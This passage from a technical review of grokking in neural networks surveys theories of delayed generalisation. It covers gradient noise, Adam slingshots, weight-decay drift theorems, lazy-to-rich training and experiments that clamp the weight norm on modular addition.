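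Omnigrok found that the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay, but a noise-driven search in a normalised network would give almost the same relationship. Li, Wang and Yu report image experiments in which test accuracy, measured after lowering the learning rate, kept improving after the weight norm had settled, which shrinking weights alone can't explain.

### Grokking without gradient noise

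Gradient noise is not necessary for grokking, because networks still grok without it. The modular-addition runs of Nanda, Varma and Kataria all used the full batch and fixed labels, and the networks grokked. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports that Gromov (2023) saw the same with plain full-batch gradient descent, which rules out Adam as the cause too. It also cites late generalisation in kernel machines, which aren't trained by SGD.

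Noise can still matter where it is present, as it did in Power and colleagues' comparison of training methods. *The Order Is The Message* attributes the whole delay in its own experiment to the order of the training examples, but accepts that this explanation may not apply to full-batch training. It also cites Grokfast, which speeds up grokking by strengthening the slowly changing part of the gradient and weakening the fast-changing part. If random fluctuations carried the weights to the generalising solution, weakening them should not help.

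*A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (Luo, Gagné and colleagues, 2026) combines noise and weight decay in a theory of Adam. It places the generalising solutions in a core, surrounded by a shell of memorising solutions, with the initial weights on another shell outside that. The delay is the time a noisy path takes to cross from the memorising shell to the core. The noise strength depends on η/b, the learning rate divided by the batch size. The theory predicts that as η/b increases, the squared norm at which the network first fits its data falls and then rises. Luo, Gagné and colleagues saw this U shape when they varied the learning rate on permutation products.

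This shows that noise affects where the network memorises, but not that noise drives it to the core. The maps of ten training paths are also weak evidence for the geometry. In a space with very many dimensions, independent starting points are almost equally far apart, so projecting them into two dimensions tends to produce a ring whatever the task.

A slow phase does not need noise either. In *A dynamic view of some anomalous phenomena in SGD*, Borkar (2025) considers a loss that depends strongly on some weights and weakly on others. The first group adjusts quickly, while the second changes slowly because its gradient is much smaller, so the loss can nearly level off between two periods of improvement. The model is deliberately simple, and it explains the plateau in the loss but not why the slow weights should improve generalisation.

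Full-batch results rule out random noise, but not every force that favours flat solutions. In the worked example, the imbalance shrinks whenever the error r is not zero, even if r isn't random. At η = 0.01, gradient descent becomes unstable where the Hessian trace exceeds 200, so near (15, 1/15) the weights jump back and forth across the curve, which also shrinks the imbalance. Once the trace falls below 200, the jumps die out and the flattening stops. A full-batch network with a large learning rate could therefore drift towards flatter solutions for a while.

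### Slingshots

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam can produce much larger jumps, long after the network has fitted its data. In *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), Thilak, Littwin and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on modular division with Adam and no weight decay. The model fitted the training data by about step 300, but its validation accuracy began to rise only after step 100,000. In between, the norm of the last layer's weights went through repeated cycles, which the team called slingshots. In each cycle, the norm grew quickly while the training loss was low and the internal features barely changed. Then the loss spiked, the norm stopped growing and the features changed rapidly.

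They suspect that the weights move into regions of increasing curvature until Adam's steps are too large for the curvature there. For a quadratic loss and a simplified version of Adam, they showed that steps of size η converge if the largest curvature is below 2ε/η, where ε is the small constant in Adam's divisor. For plain gradient descent, the limit is 2/η. With η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, these limits are 0.00002 and 2,000, so Adam can become unstable in regions far too flat to destabilise gradient descent. In the transformer, the curvature along the direction of the updates peaked when the norm stopped growing, as this explanation predicts.

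Slingshots don't depend on random batches. Thilak and colleagues saw them in full-batch training on 200 images with the adaptive optimisers AdamW and RMSProp, but not with gradient descent. In their other experiments, they found none with SGD or the adaptive optimiser Adagrad.

When they raised ε in the division task, slingshots became rarer, and eventually both slingshots and grokking disappeared. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the network had not generalised after 500,000 updates. They also report that networks which grokked without explicit regularisation almost always did so at the start of a slingshot. This suggests that slingshots help networks generalise, but a larger ε also shortens Adam's steps once the gradients are small. The networks may have failed to generalise because their weights had nearly stopped changing, rather than because there were no slingshots.

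Slingshots are a plausible explanation for the million-step run of Power and colleagues, in which a network also learned modular division without weight decay. Networks can generalise without slingshots too, since Gromov's grokked under gradient descent. Thilak and colleagues found that weight decay, or fixing the scale of the last layer's weights and inputs, gave comparable accuracy much sooner and without clear slingshots. They concluded that keeping the norms from growing uncontrollably may matter most. Adaptive steps aren't always enough on their own, because Nanda and colleagues' full-batch AdamW networks did not generalise without weight decay or dropout.

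## 2023 to 2026: proofs that weight decay produces a slow drift

Networks can grok without gradient noise, so weight decay is the main remaining candidate for what moves the weights after memorisation. Omnigrok's delay formula assumes that weight decay then acts alone, but in modular addition the training loss clearly counteracts it. From 2023, several groups analysed the combined effect of weight decay and the training loss and proved how the weights move.

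Most of them used gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the learning rate η goes to zero. The weights then follow a smooth path,

dw/dt = −∇L(w) − λw,

where L is the training loss and λ is the strength of weight decay. One unit of time corresponds to 1/η training steps.

### Large initial weights and a late switch

In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) studied networks that start with very large weights and train with weak weight decay, as Omnigrok's image networks did. They assume a smooth, homogeneous network, whose outputs scale as the Lth power of its weights. The initial weights are α times a fixed vector that makes the network's first outputs zero. As α grows, the weight decay strength λ shrinks as a negative power of α.

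When the weights are this large, a tiny relative change in them greatly alters the outputs, so the network can fit its data while its weights barely change direction. In this lazy regime, it behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and researchers call the solution it reaches a kernel solution.

Lyu and colleagues proved that the network stays at the kernel solution until just before time

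t = (ln α)/λ,

and that shortly afterwards it comes close to a quite different solution. In regression, this is a stationary point of the problem of fitting the data with the smallest possible weight norm. In classification, it is a stationary point of the problem of maximising the normalised margin. The switch becomes sharp as α grows: for any small fraction c, it happens between (1 − c) and (1 + c) times the stated time once α is large enough. Omnigrok's formula has the same form, with w₀/w_c in place of α.

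The switch comes late because the weights shrink as αe^(−λt) while their direction hardly changes. The smaller they get, the more their direction has to change for the network to keep fitting the data. The required change is proportional to (αe^(−λt))^(−L). With L = 2 and α = 1,000, it starts at about one part in a million, then reaches 1% at time 4.6/λ and 100% at 6.9/λ. The features can therefore stay as they were for most of the wait, but then have to change substantially in a comparatively short time.

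The team tested this on a table-completion task that resembles the original grokking experiments. They trained the network on 5% of the entries in a 97 × 97 multiplication table, and it had to fill in the rest. The kernel solution puts zero in every missing entry. The smallest-norm solution tends to have low rank, and a multiplication table has rank 1 because each entry is a row number times a column number. Gradient descent fitted the known entries in about 10 steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million. With their settings (α = 10, η = 0.1, λ = 0.0001), ln α/(ηλ) is 230,000 steps. This discrepancy is not surprising, because the theorem describes the limit of very large α and α was only 10 here.

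In the same paper, a two-layer ReLU network trained on addition modulo 97 with full-batch gradient descent had fitted the training pairs after a million steps and generalised by about ten million. Here 1/(ηλ) is 5 million steps, which is the right order of magnitude for the delay. Larger initial weights or weaker decay lengthened the delay. Without decay, the network still generalised eventually, but its accuracy rose gradually.

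The theorem requires smooth networks, so it formally excludes ReLU. It guarantees only a stationary point, which may not have the smallest norm or the largest margin. It also shows that the network comes close to such a point at some moment after the switch, but not that it stays there.

### A linear model with an exact solution

In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) found a delay in a model that has no features to learn. A linear student has to copy a linear teacher from N random examples, each consisting of d numbers. If D is the difference between the student's weights and the teacher's, the losses are

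training loss = DᵀΣD,  test loss = DᵀD,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. Gradient descent quickly removes the error in directions along which the training inputs vary a lot, and slowly removes it where they vary little. Errors in those slow directions add little to the training loss but count fully towards the test loss, so the test loss falls later.

Following Omnigrok, the team counted an answer as correct if its error was below a small threshold. With more examples than weights, so that q = d/N is below 1, the delay between 95% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy is approximately

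ln(1/(1 − √q)) / (2η(1 − √q)²)

steps. At η = 0.01, that is about 40 steps for q = 0.1 and 56,000 for q = 0.9. There is no weight decay in this formula, so a long delay is possible without it when the training set only just determines the answer.

With fewer examples than weights, the training inputs do not vary in some directions. The gradient of the training loss never changes the weights there, so without weight decay a fraction 1 − 1/q of the initial test loss remains. Weight decay shrinks the student's weights in those directions over a time proportional to 1/λ, but it pulls them towards zero rather than towards the teacher's weights. In Levi and colleagues' setup, where student and teacher start with weights of the same typical size, their formula implies that decay removes only half of the remaining loss. That half comes from the student's random starting weights, and the other half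 remains because the examples carry no information about the teacher's weights in those directions.

### The two-phase theorem

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, described the drift for a much wider class of models, without requiring large initial weights or a particular architecture. Their theorem assumes that the training loss is smooth and that training without decay would keep the weights bounded. The minima must also form a smooth surface, with the loss curving upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction that leaves it. If the network can fit its data exactly, this surface is a connected piece of the zero-loss set.

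The theorem concerns the limit in which λ tends to zero. In the fast phase, which covers any fixed stretch of time, decay this weak makes almost no difference, so the weights approach the zero-loss set along nearly the same path as they would without it. The slow phase takes place at times of order 1/λ, when the small effects of decay have added up.

To see what happens in the slow phase, take a point w on the zero-loss set. Decay pulls the weights towards the origin with force −λw, which has one part perpendicular to the surface and one part along it. The perpendicular part pushes the weights off the surface, where the training loss rises and its gradient pushes them back. The two balance at a distance proportional to λ. Along the surface the training loss is flat, so nothing opposes the other part, and the weights move according to

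dw/dt = −λP(w)w.

Here P(w) is the projection onto the directions along the zero-loss surface, in which the Hessian has eigenvalue zero. The norm falls fastest in the direction −w, so the projection of −w is the direction along the surface in which the norm falls fastest.

The proof uses a function Φ(w), defined as the point where training without decay would end if it started from w. Every point on a decay-free path has the same end point, so following the gradient of the training loss doesn't change Φ, and only decay does. Boursier and colleagues could therefore follow Φ instead of w, which removes the strong pull of the training loss from the equation. They then showed that w stays close to Φ.

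The equation also gives the speed at which the norm falls:

d(ln‖w‖)/dt = −λ‖P(w)w‖²/‖w‖².

Omnigrok's formula is the case where the whole decay force lies along the surface, so the ratio on the right is 1. If the part of the force along the surface has only a tenth of the total squared length, the norm falls ten times more slowly. This may be why the norm shrinks much less in modular addition than it would under decay alone, although the theorem doesn't cover those transformers.

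The initial weights and the training data determine the whole drift. In Li, Wang and Arora's theorem on gradient noise, which uses the same function Φ, noise still moves the weights in a random walk along the zero-loss set. A deterministic drift agrees better with the regular timing of Kataria's repeated runs, because the initial weights are then the main source of variation.

The drift stops where P(w)w = 0, which means the line from the origin to w meets the surface at a right angle. A flat surface has only one such point, and it has the smallest norm. A curved surface can have several, including saddles and local minima of the norm, so the final solution may depend on where training started. Boursier and colleagues proved that for small λ the final weights lie close to one of these stationary points. If the drift leads to a strict local minimum of the norm, the weights end close to that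 minimum.

They illustrated the theorem by recovering a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half of its entries. Gradient descent with λ = 0.001 fitted the known entries by about time 1, with a large weight norm and a high test loss. From about time 100, all but three of the learned matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its independent components, began to shrink towards zero. By about time 10,000, the network had recovered the original matrix. A ReLU network learning a curve from ten points behaved similarly, although the theorem excludes ReLU.

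The theorem also doesn't cover the standard grokking experiments. With cross-entropy, training without decay makes the weights grow without limit once the network fits its data, which violates the assumption that they stay bounded. The theorem doesn't cover AdamW either, because AdamW's rescaled steps don't follow the gradient flow that the theorem describes.

### Learning addition from one example

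Musat (2025, *The Geometry of Grokking*) independently reached almost the same conclusion and illustrated it with a model small enough to work through by hand. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and must learn to add three numbers from the single training example 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Its zero-loss set is the plane w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 3. The correct weights, (1, 1, 1), are the point on that plane closest to the origin.

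Suppose that the weights start at (5, −1, 2) and the training loss is ½r², where r = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 3 is the training residual. (This choice of starting point and the numbers below come from direct calculation.) The gradient is r(1, 1, 1), so each step is

w ← w − η[r(1, 1, 1) + λw].

The training loss can only change the three weights by equal amounts, so it moves the model to about (4, −2, 1). These weights fit the example but differ from the correct rule by (3, −3, 0). This difference lies along the plane, where only weight decay acts, so it shrinks as exp(−λt).

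With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, each step multiplies the training residual by about 0.7, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 13 steps, or 15 by the continuous-time formula. The error along the plane shrinks by 0.1% per step, so the same reduction takes about 4,600 steps.

| Step | Answer to 1 + 1 + 1 (training) | Answer to 2 + 1 + 0 (test) | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 9.00 | 5.48 |
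| 15 | 3.00 | 5.96 | 4.53 |
| 1,000 | 2.99 | 4.09 | 2.33 |
| 4,600 | 2.99 | 3.02 | 1.73 |

The training answer settles at 2.99 because decay holds the weights slightly off the plane.

Flatness cannot explain the late improvement in this model. The Hessian has eigenvalues 3, 0 and 0 everywhere, so all solutions are equally flat. Label noise changes the residual r, but the loss gradient is still a multiple of (1, 1, 1), so it never moves the weights along the plane. The improvement comes entirely from the falling norm. Late generalisation therefore does not require a drift to flatter solutions, but a linear model can't show how much flatness matters in networks where it varies.

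Musat's general argument covers smooth networks with a squared-error loss and at least as many weights as training equations. First, if training starts from a zero-loss solution, the weights stay as close as we like to the set of such solutions, provided weight decay is weak enough. Second, for almost every choice of target outputs, this set has no singular points, such as places where it crosses itself. Third, near a smooth part of the set, the gradient of the training loss becomes perpendicular to the set as the weights approach it, so the loss has almost no influence on movement along the set.

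"Almost every" here means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of all possible targets. The targets in arithmetic tables are zeros and ones in a regular pattern, not random draws from that space, so they could be exceptions to the theorem.

### Testing the drift on modular addition

Musat also measured how closely real training follows the predicted direction. He trained small two-layer ReLU networks on modular addition with a squared-error loss, and at every step compared the change in the weights with the direction that lowers the norm fastest within the zero-loss set. The two agreed best while the networks were generalising. We would expect this if norm reduction drives the late improvement, but the correlation could have other causes.

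His second experiment is stronger because it removes the other forces. He simulated a network with 512 hidden units learning addition modulo 37 from 70% of the pairs. The simulation updates only the first layer, W₁. For each W₁, it calculates the smallest second layer that fits the training data exactly, so the training loss is zero throughout. The first layer then moves to reduce

‖W₁‖² + Tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y),

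where H contains the hidden units' outputs on the training examples and Y the correct answers. The second term is the squared norm of that smallest second layer, so the whole expression is the smallest squared norm with which the network can fit the data, given its first layer.

In five runs from different random starts, test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and became perfect after about 2,000. Musat examined the first layer in one run and found the numbers arranged on circles, as in the trigonometric solution that Nanda and colleagues found. Because there was no gradient noise and the network already fitted the training data, reducing the norm along the zero-loss set was enough to make this network learn the rule. The networks may also have become flatter, but the simulation didn't use flatness to choose the updates. It assumes that the second layer adapts instantly, which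 ordinary training only approximates, and it doesn't cover cross-entropy.

### From a smaller norm to generalisation

The general theorems prove that the norm falls, but not that the solution with the smaller norm generalises. Boursier and colleagues state that their result concerns optimisation and does not by itself imply a lower test loss. As the two-weight addition model showed, pulling the weights towards zero finds the right rule only if that rule has the smallest norm. Lyu and colleagues constructed a two-class task on which a network's test accuracy reached 100% and later, as weight decay took effect, fell to nearly 50%, no better than guessing.

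To close the gap, a proof also needs an assumption about the rule. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, supplied one for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. The student model computes a weighted sum of m fixed features and learns from n examples, where m > n. A teacher of the same form, with weights θ*, produces the answers, so a student with weights θ* would be exactly right. The student's initial weights are random, with variance ν².

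As in the three-weight model, the student's weights have one part that affects the training answers and another that doesn't. Gradient descent quickly corrects the first part. Weight decay multiplies the second part by 1 − ηλ at each step, and the student answers new questions badly until that part is small. Xu and colleagues proved that the time to fit the data has an upper limit that does not depend on λ, while the time to generalise has a lower limit proportional to 1/(ηλ). Weakening the decay can therefore make the delay as long as we like. Larger initial weights also lengthen it, but only logarithmically.

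They then proved that the student eventually generalises. The teacher fits every training example exactly, so a student that minimises the training loss plus the decay penalty cannot end with a larger norm than the teacher. Linear functions with such small weights are too limited to fit many examples by accident, so with enough examples, any such function with low training error must also have low test error. The number of examples required grows with the fourth power of the teacher's norm, so the argument works only when the teacher's weights are small relative to the amount of data. Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size expresses a similar condition for networks.

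Xu and colleagues describe this as the first proof that covers all three stages of grokking: early fitting, lasting failure on new data and eventual generalisation. Lyu and colleagues had come close for matrix completion. They proved that the network fills the missing entries with zeros until just before the switch, and that gradient flow eventually recovers the matrix if it has seen enough entries. They did not bound how long the recovery takes.

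The experiments on ridge regression are less convincing than the theorem. The default setting has 100 examples, 1,000 features, a decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 1. Under the bounds, the student fits the data within about 1,500 steps and generalises no sooner than about 12,000. The student counted as having generalised once its mean squared test error fell below 0.01. But the teacher's weights have norm 1 and each feature has variance 1/1,000, so a student that always outputs zero has an error of only 0.001. A student could therefore pass the test just by losing its random initial weights, without learning anything about the teacher. This problem is greater in the experiments with fully trained two-layer networks, where the correct output is always zero. These runs confirm the predicted timing but provide little evidence about how decay helps a network find a rule.

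The theorem itself can cover harder cases, because with enough examples the error it guarantees can be far smaller than the teacher's typical output. But it requires that the student can represent the teacher exactly. Xu and colleagues leave open what happens when the student can't, and whether a similar proof is possible for a network that moves from the lazy to the rich regime, in which it learns new features. The complete proof doesn't yet cover modular addition, the task that made grokking famous, because grokking there requires such features.

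### What makes test accuracy jump?

The drift is smooth, but test accuracy in grokking often rises abruptly, partly because accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong. Levi and colleagues showed that in their linear model the test loss falls steadily, and nothing special happens to the weights when accuracy rises. Accuracy rises when the predictions come within a threshold that the researchers chose, so they call the jump an artefact of how accuracy is defined.

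The three-weight model shows the size of this effect. Suppose each test question is three random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and an answer counts as correct if it is within 0.1 of the true sum. Once the model has fitted the training data, its error halves about every 700 steps. Accuracy rises from 2% to just 10% by step 1,700, then reaches 50% at step 3,400 and 95% at step 4,400. Papers on grokking usually plot training steps on a logarithmic axis, which makes the rise look steeper. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 10,000 steps, the climb from 10% to 95% takes up a tenth of the width.

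In classification, the threshold is the point where the correct answer's score exceeds the highest score of any wrong answer. If a network stored a separate fact for each question, it could cross this threshold at widely different times for different questions. In modular addition, one trigonometric mechanism supports the correct answer to every question, so as it grows stronger, the network should start answering many held-out questions correctly at about the same time.

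Thresholds can't be the whole explanation, because in Nanda and colleagues' main run the held-out loss also dropped sharply, and the loss has no threshold. The weights may therefore change faster at some times than at others. In Lyu and colleagues' theorem, large weights shrink exponentially, and most of the change in their direction comes near the end. In Boursier and colleagues' equation, the weights can slow down and then speed up again if their path passes close to a saddle of the norm within the zero-loss set, where P(w)w almost vanishes. The theorem doesn't establish whether networks learning modular addition pass such points, so this has to be tested by experiment.

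## Does weight norm cause the delay? Tests from 2023 to 2026

Weight decay lowers the norm of a network that has fitted its data, but this alone doesn't show that the falling norm makes the network generalise, because the norm might fall after the network has already found a more efficient solution. Nanda and colleagues took their runs as evidence that grokking requires weight decay. From 2023, other researchers found networks that generalise late without it, and a few held the norm at chosen values to see how the delay changed.

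### Late generalisation with a rising norm

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a network with 100 hidden units on addition modulo 23. They trained it on 90% of the 529 pairs, using a squared-error loss and plain gradient descent with no weight decay. The network fitted the training pairs early and generalised late, and its weight norm rose during training. The test set had only 53 pairs, so each one counts for about two percentage points of accuracy, but the team saw the same curves for most other moduli they tried.

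This is the clearest counterexample to the norm account because it has no weight decay, random batches or adaptive steps. It also differs from drift along the zero-loss set, where the training loss is exactly zero. Here only the gradient of that loss could move the weights, so it can't have been exactly zero during the delay. Kumar and colleagues describe the early fit as imperfect, and the small remaining error was apparently enough for the network to reach a generalising solution.

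Golechha (2024) reported late generalisation on more ordinary data, the MNIST digits and IMDb reviews. According to *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, these networks generalised outside the expected range of norms, sometimes without weight decay and with a rising norm. Golechha concluded that the norm correlates with grokking but doesn't cause it. However, the expected range depends on the loss function, and Liu and colleagues found a wider one with cross-entropy than with squared error.

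The rising norms in *When Data Falls Short* are weaker evidence because each network was a student that learned partly from a teacher's output probabilities. The teacher was a network that had already generalised on addition or subtraction modulo 113, and the student's task used modulus 107. With 20% of the pairs and no teacher, the student didn't generalise within 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay. With the teacher, it generalised quickly, even without weight decay. The teacher's probabilities contain information about the operation that the training answers lack, so the result shows that a generalising solution can have a large norm, but is less informative about how a network finds one without a teacher.

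### From lazy to rich training

Kumar and colleagues explain grokking as a late change in how the network learns. In lazy training, the output closely follows a straight-line approximation,

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where w₀ are the initial weights and the slopes ∇f(w₀, x) are the fixed features. In rich training, the slopes change too. On this account, the network first fits its data with whatever features it started with, and generalises later when it has learned better ones.

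They studied this in a task simple enough to analyse. Each input is a list of D random numbers, and the answer is half the square of one fixed weighted sum of them. The number of examples needed to learn this is proportional to D² for a lazy network and to D for a rich one. Between those amounts, a lazy network can fit the examples but not generalise. In their runs, a network trained on 50 examples never generalised, one trained on 120 generalised late, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together.

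The initial features in this network respond mainly to linear functions, but the target has no linear part. Training first uses the linear features, which raises the test loss. After 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, the hidden units' weights start to line up with the direction that determines the answer, and the test loss falls. Here too, the weight norm rises without weight decay.

Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. With a larger α, a smaller change in the weights produces the same change in output, so training stays lazy for longer. At α = 100, for example, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far as at α = 1. On the polynomial task, on MNIST and in the testbed transformer, raising α lengthened the delay and lowering it removed the delay, although the norm of the initial weights stayed the same.

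They concluded that large initial weights delay generalisation because they make training lazy, not because generalising solutions have a smaller norm. But the α experiments alone can't separate these explanations, because the critical norm also depends on the scale of the outputs. In a two-layer homogeneous network, multiplying the output by four should halve the critical norm, which doubles the ratio of the unchanged initial norm to the critical norm. This matches their finding that feature learning in a two-layer network depends on α times the square of the initial weight scale. The α results therefore count against a fixed critical norm, but only the runs in which the norm rose count against the idea that it has to fall.

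Other work also ties the delay to scale. *Position* (2025) lists smaller initial weights, smaller outputs, larger targets and smaller inputs as ways to remove it. Each reduces the size of the weights relative to the target. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) controlled the delay with only a multiplier on the weights. In modular addition, every seed reached 100% test accuracy with final losses within 5% of each other, whether it generalised late or promptly.

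Weight decay also has a different role in the lazy-training explanation. To stay lazy, a network's weights have to move in a coordinated way that leaves the features unchanged, and weight decay disrupts this by shrinking all of them. Kumar and colleagues cite a proof that weight decay changes the features at a rate proportional to its strength, which fits the inverse proportion between decay and delay. In the testbed transformer, raising the decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. Boursier and colleagues likewise suggest that weight decay can trigger or speed up the change from lazy to rich training, which comes later and less sharply without it.

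A move from lazy to rich training doesn't explain grokking in every network. When Kumar and colleagues compared the testbed transformer with its linear approximation, the two diverged early in training, yet the transformer still generalised late. They concluded that such a move is sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

### Rounding errors

Weight decay might also help because computers store numbers with limited precision. *When Data Falls Short* credits this idea to *Grokking at the edge of numerical stability*, by Prieto and colleagues (2025). Cross-entropy loss converts scores to probabilities with exponentials, and it keeps falling as the gap between the right answer's score and the others grows. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e⁻¹⁷ rounds to exactly 1. Once the gap exceeds about 17, or slightly more when there are many wrong answers, the computed loss is zero and part of its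 gradient disappears. Weight decay keeps the scores small enough to avoid this.

Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with StableMax, a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. This sped up grokking. In *When Data Falls Short*, networks with StableMax generalised after about 6,000 steps, while networks in earlier work usually took 10,000 or so.

Rounding errors could therefore explain why some networks without weight decay get stuck, but they can't easily explain all of weight decay's benefit. *When Data Falls Short* used StableMax in a comparison without a teacher, on 30% of the pairs, and the networks without weight decay still hadn't generalised after 15,000 steps.

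### The same norm with different results

In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) found evidence that weight norm alone does not decide when a network generalises. They trained networks of 4, 8 and 12 layers on MNIST, starting from weights eight times the standard size and using a weight decay of 0.01. At each depth, they compared two training set sizes. The norm curves largely overlapped and fell smoothly, but the accuracy curves differed. With 7,000 images, the deeper networks improved in two separate stages, neither of which was visible in the norm curves.

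The overlap would be expected if weight decay caused almost all of the change in norm. With decoupled decay and the experiment's learning rate of 0.001, it would shrink the weights to about 37% of their initial size over the 100,000 steps, whatever the training data. Omnigrok also allows the critical norm to depend on the amount of data, so two networks could follow the same norm curve and reach their critical norms at different times. The experiment shows that the norm alone is not enough to predict generalisation, but it doesn't rule out a critical norm that depends on the data.

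A second result in the same paper is harder to reconcile with Omnigrok, whose formula predicts a longer delay when weight decay is weaker. With 5,000 images, the network generalised without a delay at a decay of 0.005, the weakest tested, but with a delay at 0.01. With 2,000 images, the results were closer to the prediction, as the network with the weakest decay never generalised.

Fan and colleagues found that the rank of the features, which is the number of independent directions a layer's outputs use, followed accuracy more closely than the weight norm did. The rank fell when the networks moved from overfitting to generalising, and it fell twice in the two-stage runs. This is still a correlation, because the researchers didn't set the rank directly.

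*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports that Minegishi and colleagues found that a sparse subnetwork, in which most connections are missing, generalised sooner than a dense network with the same norm. The delay therefore depends on the network's structure as well as its norm. However, researchers usually find such subnetworks by pruning a trained network, so the choice of connections may already contain some information about the rule.

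### When the smallest-norm solution is wrong

As the two-weight addition model showed, weight decay can also pull a model away from the rule, depending on the penalty used. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct rule is to return the second number, and the only training example is (1, 2) with answer 2. The correct weights are (0, 1), with norm 1. The weights (0.4, 0.8) also fit the example and have norm 0.89, so weight decay favours them. If the penalty were the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute weights, it would favour the correct weights, with a penalty of 1 instead of 1.2.

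*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* tested this on a larger scale. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau trained a linear model to recover 100 coefficients, five of them nonzero, from 30 examples. With a weak L1 penalty, the model fitted the examples first and recovered the correct coefficients much later. With ordinary weight decay and large initial weights, the test error also dropped abruptly after a delay because the initial weights shrank, but the model never found the correct coefficients.

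They proved that weight decay can't recover the part of the answer that lies outside the directions covered by the examples. For 30 random examples and 100 coefficients, that part contains 70% of the squared length of the correct answer on average. They found a similar contrast when they completed a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 2 from 70 measurements. Penalising the sum of the matrix's singular values led to late generalisation, while weight decay on its entries did not recover the right matrix.

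Notsawo and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of penalties, the slow second phase takes a time proportional to 1/(ηβ), where η is the learning rate and β is the strength of the penalty. Whether the network generalises at the end of this phase depends on whether the penalty favours the rule. When they trained a network on addition modulo 97 with an L1 penalty, it generalised late while its L2 weight norm rose.

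Which penalty favours the rule depends on how the model represents it. In the sparse task of Li, Wang and Arora, each coefficient is u² − v². The minimum of u² + v² for a coefficient c is |c|, so ordinary weight decay on u and v acts as an L1 penalty on the coefficients. A small weight norm would then favour the sparse solution. The failure of weight decay in the linear model therefore depends on how that model represents its coefficients, as well as on the sparsity of the problem.

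### Holding the norm fixed

The experiments described above compare networks whose norms changed on their own or under a penalty. In June 2026, Khanh and colleagues set the norm directly. They trained a two-layer network on 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 59, using full-batch AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. They counted the network as having generalised when its test accuracy reached 90%.

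They first let the network train freely to measure its critical norm, the norm at which it generalises. The norm rose while the network memorised, peaked near step 340 and then fell. When they varied the training set from 30% to 65% of the pairs, the critical norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4, and at the other moduli it also varied by only 1–2% across training fractions. It changed more with weight decay, from about 49 at a decay of 3 to 55 at 1 and 63 at 0.3.

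They then repeated the training with the same initial weights and data. Once the network had memorised but before it generalised, they began rescaling all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6, the critical norm in the free runs. They ran each setting with 16 seeds and a limit of 30,000 steps. The table gives the median number of steps to generalise.

| Held norm, relative to critical | Held norm | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
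|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

Networks generalised at every norm, so none of these values is a threshold they must cross, but networks held at larger norms took much longer. Between 0.85 and 1.25 times the critical norm, the time to generalise grew exponentially, roughly doubling for each additional 10% of the critical norm. The growth was slower at 1.30. In two of the four settings at 1.30, only 12 to 14 of the 16 seeds generalised within the limit, so those medians are slightly too low.

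The limit on training time affects how we read such experiments. At a norm of 1.30 and a learning rate of 0.001, no seed generalised before step 20,000. The team had concluded in an earlier report, which used a 20,000-step limit, that a high norm prevents grokking. When they later allowed 160,000 steps, every seed at that norm generalised.

The exponential may also explain why free runs generalise at such a consistent norm even though no particular norm is necessary. The network learns the rule slowly while the norm is high and faster as it falls, so most of the progress happens within a narrow range of norms near the end. With weaker decay, the norm falls more slowly, so the network has more time to learn at larger norms and should generalise at a larger norm, which matches the values of 49, 55 and 63.

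Khanh and colleagues tested whether rescaling the weights after every step itself slows training. Networks held at exactly the critical norm took about as long to generalise as networks trained without rescaling. When the weights were rescaled only once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the critical norm, and then trained freely, the time to generalise stayed within about 15% of that of an unrescaled run. Networks that started from small weights drifted back up to the usual norm and generalised at the usual time. In these runs, the time to generalise depended on the norm over a long stretch of training.

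They repeated the test with four other moduli. At 41, 53 and 71, the time grew at nearly the same exponential rate. At 31, the network whose norm was held at 0.85 times its critical value memorised but did not generalise in the time allowed, so a norm can also be too small. The result was more limited for sparse parity, the task of finding which few bits determine an answer. There, the norm at generalisation depended on the amount of data, and holding the norm high had the same effect as using weaker weight decay.

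For modular addition, the team claims that no weight decay could reproduce the slow, high-norm runs. But they compared decays of 1 to 8, and their free runs at a decay of 0.3 generalised at a norm of about 63, the same level as the clamp at 1.15. The claim therefore looks too strong, though the clamp's effect doesn't depend on it.

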